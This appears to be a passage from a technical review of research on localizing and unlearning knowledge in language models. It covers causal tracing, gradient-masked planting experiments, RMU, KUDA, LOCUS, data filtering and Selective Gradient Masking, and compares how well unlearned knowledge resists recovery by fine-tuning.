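Attribution patching produced a model that never gave the right answer in one format but usually gave it in the other, so the knowledge was clearly still there. Training the fact-lookup layers worked much better, but the resulting model picked the right sport from four options only 11.0% of the time, well below the roughly 25% expected from a model that knew nothing. It may have learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which would be an easy solution because none of the athletes it had to remember played basketball.

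A second experiment makes this shortcut less useful. Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. Following Deeb and Roger, they then retrained the models on the correct sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back when they had edited components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when they had edited the fact-lookup layers. Probes also recovered the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited by output tracing, but much less well from those of models edited at the fact-lookup layers.

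Guo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that location matters for unlearning. They tested whether the old answer came back when they changed the format or retrained the model, and the choice of components made a large difference. This doesn't contradict Hase and Bansal, who mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer.

The controls, however, weaken the case that the knowledge has a specific location. On the relearning test, editing random components, random MLP layers, all the MLP layers or the whole model did nearly as well as editing the fact-lookup layers. Much of the gap between 63% and 20% may therefore exist because output tracing picks unusually bad places to edit. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the knowledge returned for any choice of components, so the relearning test could not distinguish between them. Editing the fact-lookup layers clearly outperformed editing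 random ones on multiple-choice questions. But Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for the fact-lookup layers and reused them for random MLP layers, which may have put the random layers at a disadvantage.

The fact-lookup region is also very large, containing about 1.1 billion weights for one set of 16 CounterFact facts. The researchers retrained those weights instead of deleting them. Their results suggest that developers should target the layers where facts enter the running total, but deleting a region that large would also remove much of the model's other knowledge.

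## Experiments in which the true location is known

Guo and colleagues found that unlearning a fact works better in some layers than in others, but they could not check whether those layers held the facts, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores anything. A researcher could check a causal trace against integrated gradients, but the two methods might pick the same layers only because both favor retrieval steps or neurons near the output. A third method with the same bias would agree with them too. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that this kind of check is circular. Like several other groups, they avoid the problem by deciding where the knowledge will go before the model learns it.

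### Planting knowledge by masking gradients

In ordinary training, each update changes every weight according to its gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to that weight. Researchers can confine the learning to chosen weights by multiplying the gradient by a mask $m$, a list with a one for each weight that may change and a zero for every other weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla L)$$

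Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

In a small example, a layer has two inputs, one output and weights $[0, 0]$. The "fact" is that the input $(1, 1)$ should give 2, and the error is half the squared difference between the output and 2. The output is 0, so the gradient is $(-2, -2)$, and an ordinary update would raise both weights equally. With the mask $(1, 0)$ and a step size of 1, the weights become $[2, 0]$. The layer now gives 2, and the first weight is the ground-truth region because only that weight changed.

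Suppose a researcher now wants the layer to forget the fact and give 0 again. Gradient updates can achieve this in any of three places:

| Weights allowed to change | New weights | Output for $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| The first, which holds the fact | $[0, 0]$ | 0 |
| The second, which does not | $[2, -2]$ | 0 |
| Both | $[1, -1]$ | 0 |

All three have the same output-level score. But in the second row, the fact is still in the first weight, and the second weight only cancels it. Any later training that moved the second weight back toward zero would restore the fact.

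In the third row, the update changed both weights by the same amount, although only one of them held the fact. The gradient for each weight here depends on its input and the error in the output, not on how the weight got its value. An unlearning method that follows the gradient therefore has no particular tendency to find the weights that learned the fact.

### Whether locating methods find planted text

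In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested locating methods on text they had planted in models. They chose 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models whose training data was older. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the values in a model's MLP layers and trained only those until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested whether five locating methods could find the neurons that contained the trained values.

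One method uses integrated gradients, which were also used to search for knowledge neurons. Another ranks neurons by how active they are, and a third disables neurons one at a time. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They evaluate all the neurons together and search for a small set that still lets the model recite the sentence.

Hard Concrete did very well. When the sentence was in 0.1% of the values and the method could select only that many neurons, about half of its selections were right (46% to 56%, depending on the model). When it could select five times as many, it found 68% to 94% of the trained neurons, although more than four in five of its selections were then necessarily wrong. Under the same conditions, integrated gradients found 85% in one model but only 30% to 40% in the other three.

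Locating methods can find planted text far better than chance, and some are much better than others. The scores may be slightly too low, because Chang and colleagues counted every trained value as part of the memory but acknowledge that some may contribute nothing. A method that correctly left those values out would score lower for it. The text was easier to find when they planted it in fewer weights, possibly because it was more concentrated there, so a method could do worse on knowledge that a model had spread more widely.

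Chang and colleagues ran a second test on text that models had memorized during their original training, including quotations, mailing addresses and computer code. The true location of this text is unknown, so they disabled the neurons each method selected and measured what share of the text's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The table shows the change in this share, in percentage points, after disabling 0.5% of the neurons in a model with 6.9 billion weights.

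| Method | Target sequence | Other memorized sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Most active neurons | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The methods ranked in broadly the same order as on planted text, which is some evidence that tests on planted text can identify methods that also work on natural text. However, Hard Concrete searches for the neurons a model needs to recite a sequence, so it has a built-in advantage in a test that removes neurons and checks whether the model can still recite it.

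Disabling the neurons identified for one mailing address also impaired the model's recall of other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The search may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. Chang and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not know where the natural text was stored. If the model shares neurons between related texts, no method could find a region that holds only one address, and a developer might likewise be unable to find a region that holds knowledge of smallpox but not of measles.

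The natural text also seemed to be spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, disabling a few neurons in each of 47 layers erased more of a sequence than disabling the same total number in any single layer except the first, where the damage extended to other sequences.

### Unlearning inside and outside the planted region

A developer also needs to know whether finding the right region makes unlearning work better. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using TOFU's invented authors. They first compared regions chosen by three locating methods with random regions of the same size. Each region contained 10% of the values in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

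One of the methods chooses the values that contribute most to the layer's output. MemFlex compares the gradients for the forget set and the retain set, and chooses places where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. WAGLE estimates how much changing each weight would help the model forget, then subtracts a penalty for the expected damage to performance on the retain set. Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to choose whole values, because MemFlex normally chooses larger components and WAGLE chooses individual weights.

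In each region, they unlearned the forget set with NPO (negative preference optimization), which makes the original answers less probable. If $r$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$$

Pushing the answer's probability down at full strength can ruin a model, because the push continues long after the model has stopped giving the answer. With NPO, the strength of the push is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start. The strength starts at 1 and, with the $\beta = 0.5$ that Lee and colleagues used, falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a hundred times less probable.

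Unlearning methods can look better or worse depending on when researchers stop them, since a model that forgets more usually also loses more of what it should keep. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the whole trade-off by mixing the original and unlearned weights in 21 proportions and testing how well each mixture completed the answers in the forget and retain sets. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if a model can forget everything in the forget set without losing anything in the retain set.

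Random regions did best in both models. In Llama, the area was 0.529 for random regions, 0.525 for WAGLE, 0.522 for the most active values and 0.491 for MemFlex. The differences were larger in OLMo, where random regions scored 0.582 and the best locating method scored 0.542. Random regions also did better on a second measure, which compared how well the models had forgotten when they retained 95% of their general usefulness.

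The locating methods might have picked the wrong places. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues chose where the model would learn the forget set. They trained a model on the retain set, updating all its weights, then trained it on the forget set while allowing only a random 10% of the MLP values to change. They then unlearned the forget set either in that ground-truth region or in another random 10% that did not overlap with it.

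The experiment used four unlearning methods: NPO, RMU, a version of DPO that trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know", and WGA, which lowers the probability of the original answer and concentrates on the words to which the model assigns the highest probability. The table gives the area under the trade-off curve, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Llama, ground-truth region | Llama, random region | OLMo, ground-truth region | OLMo, random region |
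|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The ground-truth region did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. No difference was statistically significant on either measure (all $p > 0.3$). The averages never differed by more than 0.007, which is more convincing than the $p$-values.

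The comparison is also fair, since the two regions had the same size and type and the researchers used the same unlearning methods on both. The result extends Hase and Bansal's finding about editing to unlearning, and it removes the objection that causal tracing may have identified the wrong layers.

Lee and colleagues suggest that unlearning may not depend on any particular region, which fits their results. They also suggest that localized unlearning may fail because no single region is responsible for the knowledge, but this cannot be true of their planted models. In those models, restoring the ground-truth region to its values from before the planting would give exactly the model that never saw the forget set. No change to any other region would do this. The unlearning methods did not find this solution because they rely on the model's outputs or activations and have no access to the earlier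 values.

Lee and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further experiment on Llama, they trained each region to make every MLP layer's output match the same layer's output in the model that never saw the forget set. The random region still did about as well as the ground-truth one. This result is stronger than matching answers alone, because the random region also reproduced much of that model's internal processing.

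However, when Lee and colleagues unlearned in the random region, the weights that held the planted facts did not change. As with the weights $[2, -2]$ in the small layer, the rest of the model must have learned to cancel or bypass them. The experiment shows that a model can keep every weight of the planted memory and still pass output-level tests as well as a model unlearned in the right place. It doesn't show how easily the facts would return, because they did not report a recovery test.

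### Measuring where unlearning changes the weights

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to compare the weights that an unlearning method changes with those that hold the knowledge. They divided 1,200 synthetic personal profiles, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. Each group had its own mask, a random 5% of the weights eligible for planting, and no two masks overlapped. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Text about a person could change only the weights in the mask for that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.

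With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized enough of the profiles to be useful. At 5%, the models still memorized fewer than with unmasked training, so Boglioni and colleagues tested unlearning only on details the models had learned. They used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set. They also checked whether masked training could be easily detected from the weights. A classifier scored 0.485, only slightly better than the 0.438 expected from guessing.

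To measure precision, they scored each weight by how much unlearning had changed it, then computed the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget masks has a higher score than a randomly chosen one outside, with ties counting as half. Suppose two weights inside the masks change by 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside change by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The weight inside changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changes weights without regard to the masks scores about 0.5.

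Boglioni and colleagues also tried scores that measure whether unlearning reversed the changes made during planting, or how much it changed a weight compared with the same method applied to a model without masked planting. They reported whichever score gave the highest AUC, which favored every method.

Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods, SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the last of which also appeared in Lee and colleagues' study. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO that adjusts for the length of each answer and doesn't compare the model with its original version. AlphaEdit edits MLP layers much as MEMIT does, but restricts each edit to directions that should not affect the facts to be preserved. For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues built an "oracle", which receives the forget masks and may change only the weights inside them. The oracle unlearns with gradient difference,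 one of the simple methods that Hong and colleagues tested.

The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns give the share of tokens in the original answers that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | AUC | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
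| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

SimNPO removed most of the answers it was meant to remove and left answers on the retain set intact, but it was hardly more likely to change a weight that held the forgotten details than one that did not. Its AUC was between 0.512 and 0.516 for every type of detail in both models, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who saw only the models' answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

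The oracle's AUC is high largely by construction, since the oracle could not change anything outside the masks. Its score probably falls short of 1 because it left some weights inside the masks unchanged. Its performance on the forget and retain sets is more informative, because it could have failed there.

The design of the test also partly explains the other methods' low scores. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the masks at random over individual weights, so a neuron could have one weight in a forget mask and the next outside it. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in a few layers, and it could not have used the model's structure to work out which weights within a matrix to leave alone. Precision was no better when Boglioni and colleagues measured it only within the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could edit, but the masks were scattered at random there too. They had also tried masks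 made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the model memorized the profiles about equally well. Repeating the main experiment with those masks would be a fairer test of such methods.

### Whether precise unlearning lasts

Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the unlearned information could be recovered. They briefly trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people, then asked up to 200 times for the details of each of the 100 people in the forget set. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, and SimNPO was in between.

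The numerical details followed a different pattern. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, although its AUC was close to chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, where its AUC was 0.500. A method can therefore resist this recovery test without being precise. Boglioni and colleagues also found that the details SimNPO and the oracle leaked often belonged to the same people, which may mean that some details are harder to remove.

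Some of SimNPO's resistance may come from general damage. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while the oracle changed it by at most 1.5. The recovery test was also mild. If it followed the procedure Boglioni and colleagues used to teach the models to answer questions, it changed only the last two layers, whereas someone with access to the weights could retrain all of them. An email address can often be predicted from a person's name, so a model that never saw the profiles would have been a useful baseline for the 200 guesses.

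A more serious problem is that the oracle is given the masks and also uses a different unlearning method from SimNPO. To find out which of these explains the difference in results, researchers would need to run gradient difference on a matched random region, as Lee and colleagues did with their four methods. Without that control, the oracle shows that unlearning in the right place can work well, but it doesn't show that the location is the reason.

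The two studies measured different things, so their differing results on whether location matters need not conflict. Lee and colleagues scored the model's outputs and found that unlearning in the right location did not improve the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. Boglioni and colleagues found that the right location had some advantage after further training. Both results are to be expected if unlearning elsewhere hides the knowledge while unlearning in the right place removes it. Guo and colleagues' results for athletes also support this explanation, since their choice of layers affected how much knowledge returned.

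Other differences between the studies could explain the results. Lee and colleagues planted facts in whole MLP values after all other training had finished, and did not use the retain set during unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues planted details in scattered individual weights, mixed them with ordinary text, and gave the oracle the retain set. The most useful next experiment would repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison and add a thorough recovery test.

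Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, provide more evidence that the place where a fact is stored need not be the best place to suppress it. They planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B either through the model's own weights or through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model. Their locating score separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.981. But when they used NPO to unlearn each of 36 facts in both places, unlearning in the place that held the fact worked better for only 17.

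LoRA was the better place for 35 of the 36 facts, so success was not a matter of chance. If Qian and colleagues planted half of the facts each way, agreement would be close to 50% because one place was almost always better. Hase and Bansal found the same pattern in editing, where which layer was edited mattered much more than where tracing had located the fact.

Qian and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a region on LACUNA's larger model, using scores that reward forgetting and penalize damage. A method based on causal effects ranked first when the unlearning method was NPO, but eighth out of ten with SimNPO. Random regions ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO. On a version of TOFU, however, random regions did better than WAGLE, MemFlex and the most active neurons, as in Lee and colleagues' study. Where the details were stored did not depend on which unlearning method was used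 afterward, so a ranking that changes with the unlearning method cannot measure how well each region matches the storage.

### Whether planted knowledge resembles natural knowledge

All these experiments assume that a model stores planted facts similarly enough to natural ones for the results to carry over. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain. They chose regions of 10% because the model could then learn the forget set about as well as it could with all its weights. But a model can learn the same answers equally well and store them differently.

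The paper's own results suggest that planted facts were easier to suppress, even in the wrong place. When NPO was applied to random regions of Llama, the trade-off score was 0.529 for authors the model had learned in the ordinary way and 0.625 for planted ones. In OLMo, the scores were 0.582 and 0.638. The order of training could also explain the difference, because the model learned the planted authors last. The paper's second measure showed no such improvement in OLMo.

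Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give a more direct reason for caution. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 others repeated 128 times each so that the models memorized them. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used integrated gradients to choose which neurons to disable. This removed the random strings very effectively and did little other damage. It removed the natural stories less effectively and did more harm to the models' ability to predict new stories.

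Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same components it uses for language in general. They also prove that, in a simplified network, ordinary training does not reach the solution that keeps memorization separate from general language ability. Random strings have little in common with other text, so the model can reuse less of what it already knows to memorize them.

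Tests with invented personal details could make hazardous knowledge look easier to isolate than it is. A driver's license number resembles a random string, so a model can learn it without learning anything else and lose it without affecting other knowledge. Knowledge of how viruses spread, by contrast, draws on thousands of related facts and on general reasoning.

Masking gradients can also change how a model is organized. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model so that repeated stories changed only certain neurons and other stories changed only the rest. It predicted new stories less well than an ordinary model. Removing the neurons reserved for the repeated stories made its predictions even worse, and the removal did more damage the longer the model had been trained. The two sets of neurons had come to depend on each other, even though they were trained on different texts.

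Boglioni and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by letting ordinary text change all the weights, and their models did about as well on general tests as models trained without masks. As a result, the weights in the masks also help the models process ordinary text. The ground-truth region is where the model learned the personal details, but it contains other knowledge too. The same is true of Lee and colleagues' models, because the values they used for planting had already been through the model's original training.

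Even a developer who knew exactly which weights changed when a model learned something could not safely set them to zero. The developer would have to undo only the changes that the unwanted text caused. This is possible in a planted model if someone kept the earlier weights, but ordinary training mixes those changes with the effects of other text.

Knowledge planted in chosen weights may still come to be stored there more naturally as training goes on. Shilov and colleagues, who reserve weights for a subject from the start of training, found that once a model had begun to use those weights, further text on the subject produced its strongest gradients there even without a mask. They tested this on a small model trained on stories in two languages, treating one language as the knowledge to be confined. A language is a broad ability used in every sentence, so it represents a field such as virology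 better than a list of phone numbers would. But a language is also much easier to distinguish from the rest of the training data than dangerous virology is from ordinary biology.

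## Claims about hazardous knowledge in particular

Hazardous knowledge is harder to locate than an invented email address because nobody has a complete list of the facts and procedures it includes, and it overlaps with ordinary science. The overlap makes even the hazardous text hard to identify. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without text on hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues built a classifier to find that text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous text, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Some of these errors come from using a classifier that takes little compute. But when a model is trained on both kinds of text, little in the training pushes it to store what it learns from each in different weights.

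The experiments also use substitutes for the most dangerous knowledge. Researchers don't want to publish that knowledge as a test, and the small models they can afford to train from scratch contain very little of it. They instead use multiple-choice questions on related subjects, Wikipedia's biology articles or even a foreign language, so their results may not hold for the dangerous knowledge itself.

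### WMDP and RMU

The most common substitute is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The questions cover knowledge related to building weapons but do not ask for instructions.

WMDP tests whether a model picks the right answer from four options. It is quick to run and covers many topics, but a model could recognize the right answers without being able to guide anyone through a procedure. Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that a model could also do badly on WMDP and still answer open-ended questions about the subject.

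Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *KUDA* that WMDP has no reference model that was never trained on hazardous knowledge, because such knowledge is so widespread in training text. A score slightly above 25% could therefore reflect surviving knowledge or an ability to rule out implausible options.

Li and colleagues published the unlearning method RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) together with WMDP. It minimizes

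$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert a(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert a(x) - a_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $a(x)$ is the model's activations at one chosen layer, and $a_0(x)$ is the original model's activations at that layer. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push the activations along it. Training changes the MLP weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it. RMU's developers picked the layers by trial and error, so the method doesn't depend on a localization claim.

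Suppose that text about smallpox produces activations of $(3, 1)$ at the chosen layer, and that $c\,u$ is $(0, 20)$. The three layers can satisfy the forget penalty by adding $(-3, 19)$ whenever they detect such text. Later layers can't use the resulting activations, so the model answers badly even if the weights that hold facts about smallpox haven't changed.

In Fang and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.8% to 29.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%. Jin and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts in three newer models by applying RMU and then fine-tuning each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, leaving out the life-science material. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3% in Qwen3.5 (83.2% before RMU), from 37.4% to 82.0% in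 Intern-S2 (83.4% before) and from 29.2% to 60.8% in Gemma 4 (78.9% before). Fine-tuning without life-science material could hardly have taught the models that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in their weights after RMU.

### KUDA

In February 2026, Fang and colleagues proposed KUDA, which chooses the layers to change by looking for where a model stores knowledge. They treat MLP layers as storing knowledge and attention as mostly combining information, following earlier work that includes Geva and colleagues' key-value account.

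The researchers choose a region by running causal tracing on 1,000 statements of ordinary facts and ranking the MLP layers by how much of the correct answer's probability each one restores. The highest-ranked layers become candidates. The researchers then examine a run of neighboring layers around each candidate, starting from the middle candidate and moving deeper, and accept the first run in which more than half of the layers are candidates. In one model, this gave layers 6 to 9. Unlearning then changes only the last matrix of each MLP layer in the run, the same matrix that ROME edits. It pushes the model's activations on the forget set away from their original direction and restricts the changes to directions that the model seldom uses on retain-set text.

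Tracing takes two to three hours per model. Fang and colleagues do it only once because they found that the effects followed a similar pattern on different datasets, so KUDA selects the same layers whether the developer wants to remove knowledge of virology or of Harry Potter. The trace can at best show which layers help the model recall facts in general, and Hase and Bansal's results give reason to doubt that it shows where the facts are stored.

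As a control, Fang and colleagues tried five other groups of layers: 3 to 6, 12 to 15, 21 to 24, 3 to 9 and 14 to 20. Unlearning in the middle or deep layers did not remove the knowledge effectively, while any choice within layers 4 to 9 worked about equally well. The depth of the edit matters, but perhaps only because early layers are better placed to influence the answer, as with ROME's edits.

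KUDA passes a basic test of specificity. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 74.2% to 28.4%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.9%. RMU lowered biology accuracy to 36.5% and MMLU accuracy to 60.0%. In a harder test on WMDP, Fang and colleagues used harmless text from neighboring fields as the retain set. KUDA again preserved more general knowledge, scoring 54.5% on MMLU compared with 51.9% for RMU.

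The evidence for the other criteria is weaker. The drop in accuracy shows that changing these layers can stop the model from answering, but not that the knowledge depends on them. The trace provides evidence about reactivation and sufficiency only for ordinary facts, and only for activations. Testing persistence would require comparing the weights with those of a model that had not learned the hazardous material, and no such model exists. Fang and colleagues write that KUDA removes 88.8% of the hazardous knowledge stored in Zephyr-7B, but this figure is an average of scores based on the model's outputs.

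Their results on MUSE, a benchmark that does have reference models, suggest that KUDA suppresses knowledge. One MUSE task is to unlearn a set of BBC news articles. On questions about the articles, the original model scored 63.4, a reference model that had never trained on them scored 33.3, and the model unlearned with KUDA scored 0.3. A model that lacked the articles would still get some answers right, so one that scores almost zero has probably learned to avoid answering. Fang and colleagues, however, count any score below the reference model's as complete forgetting. On the Harry Potter books, KUDA came much closer to the reference model, with 26.7 against 28.9.

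### LOCUS

LOCUS, from November 2026, looks for a region specific to each hazardous subject. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, pair each WMDP question with a harmless one on the same topic, written with the help of a language model. They then swap activations between the two questions, one part of the model at a time, and give each part a score:

$$C = \big[s(h) - s(h \leftarrow b)\big] + \big[s(b \leftarrow h) - s(b)\big]$$

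Here $s$ is the correct answer's score minus the average score of the wrong answers, $h$ is the hazardous question, and $b$ is the harmless one. The notation $h \leftarrow b$ means the model reads the hazardous question with one part's activations replaced by those from the harmless question. The first bracket measures necessity and the second sufficiency. If the swap lowers $s$ on the hazardous question from 4 to 1, and the reverse swap raises $s$ on the harmless question from 0.5 to 2, the part scores 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

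Das and Roy average these scores over 128 pairs. They keep the top 20% of layers, then the top 20% of the attention and MLP parts within those layers, then the top 20% of the weight matrices within those parts. They then estimate how much each weight in the remaining matrices contributes, and usually allow only the top 1% to change. The fifth of matrices with the highest scores accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, depending on the model. An even spread would give 20%, but around half of the effect still came from the other matrices.

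The sufficiency test is weaker than a transplant because it moves activations between two runs of the same model, and all of the model's knowledge is available in both. A part that only recognizes a subject and triggers its recall could therefore score highly. Das and Roy designed the pairs to share a topic and differ in intent, so the search may also favor parts that detect a dangerous purpose over parts that hold knowledge of virology. Consistent with this, in one layer of Qwen3-8B, the activations for hazardous and harmless questions formed two clusters before unlearning and a single one afterward. The model had stopped distinguishing the two kinds of question at that layer, but it could have done so without losing any facts.

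Das and Roy compared their regions with the same number of random matrices, using the same intervention. Intervening on their regions generally lowered WMDP accuracy much more when the number of matrices was small, but the advantage shrank as the number grew. This is a useful control, but they don't describe matching the random matrices by type or depth. Since unlearning works much better at some depths than at others, as Fang and colleagues also found, the fairest comparison would use random matrices from the same layers as the chosen regions.

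Unlearning biology in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%, while accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% on cybersecurity and from 59.9% to 59.3% on chemistry. Unlearning either of the other two subjects produced the same pattern, which also appeared in two other models. MMLU accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.9%, but that average could hide a much larger loss in harmless biology.

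Das and Roy trained probes to read the correct option from Qwen3-8B's activations. Before unlearning, the probes' accuracy reached about 76% in the later layers. LOCUS lowered it to about 31.5% in the region, close to guessing, while other unlearning methods left it at 67% to 68%. This is better evidence than a low test score, but a probe's failure to read an answer from the activations does not show that the weights have lost it.

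Recovery tests showed that much of the knowledge was still in the model. Das and Roy fine-tuned the unlearned model on 100 held-out biology questions. Its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 44.5% after 25 steps and to 58.4% after 100, regaining about three-quarters of what it had lost. A model unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, recovered faster, reaching 61.0% after 25 steps. Das and Roy accept that LOCUS delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. They had no comparison model that had never seen the hazardous material, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from practice with the questions, though a hundred questions can hardly have taught the model most of what it had lost.

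### Models trained on filtered data

Filtering a subject out of the training data is the obvious way to get a model that lacks knowledge of it. Shilov and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering withstands further training better than unlearning does. A filtered model can also serve as the baseline in a recovery test, since it was never trained on the subject.

Filtering has its own drawbacks. Using a classifier, O'Brien and colleagues discarded more than 8% of the training data in *Deep Ignorance*, much of it harmless. Filtering also misses hazardous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. O'Brien and colleagues found that even a model without the hazardous knowledge can use dangerous information that someone includes in a prompt.

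In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a method that uses gradient masks to confine knowledge of a subject to reserved weights. They compared it with models trained on filtered data. Their models had 254 million weights and were trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Biology articles could change only these reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change all the weights.

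They set this model's reserved weights to zero, then compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They measured each model's error in predicting held-out articles, adjusting the scores of individual words so that a few extremely improbable ones could not inflate it.

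At any given level of error on general topics, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Articles on medicine and chemistry contain a good deal of biology. The weakly filtered model learned from all of it, while in the SGTM model some of it probably went into the reserved weights, which would explain why the SGTM model did worse of the two. The SGTM model also kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model did, but it needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general topics.

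It is less clear why the SGTM model has a higher error on biology than the strictly filtered one, which was trained on neither the biology articles nor those on neighboring subjects. General damage from deleting the weights may be part of the reason. Shilov and colleagues checked that the higher error was spread over many biology words, which rules out a few bizarre failures as the cause but not mild damage.

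Their recovery test is more informative. They fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text, and measured how much biology text it needed before it could predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model trained on everything did.

| Model | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
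| SGTM, reserved weights deleted | 92 million tokens |

This is the best recovery evidence for any of these methods, because it includes models that never saw the articles. The RMU model needed only about a seventh as much text as the strictly filtered one, so it had kept most of what it knew. The SGTM model needed no less text than the strictly filtered one. It took 92 million tokens, about two-thirds of all the biology text in the dataset.

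General damage could have slowed the SGTM model's recovery, so Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the SGTM model's. Late in fine-tuning, the SGTM model recovered much like the weakly filtered one. The safest conclusion is that SGTM removed about as much biology as leaving out the biology articles would have, and that some of its extra error was easy to repair.

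### Leakage from mislabeled text

The masks kept articles labeled as biology from changing the other weights, but biology in the remaining articles could be stored in any of the weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in their small models trained on English and Spanish stories. Spanish was the knowledge to be removed, and they deliberately left some of it unlabeled.

They define leakage by comparison with ordinary training. In one run, the model read 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

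$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

For a filtered model, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish that the filter misses. In Shilov and colleagues' largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when they left up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which suggests that larger ones may separate the languages better, although the models people use are thousands of times larger.

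SGTM also made the model less efficient at learning what it was meant to keep. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model ended up about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was 80% of the way through training.

These leakage figures may be too optimistic for hazardous knowledge, which is harder to distinguish from other text than Spanish is. A paragraph about viral mutations in an article on vaccines may not activate the weights reserved for pathogen enhancement. Shilov and colleagues give no leakage figure for biology, and their models were too small for a meaningful test on WMDP.

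### Removable experts

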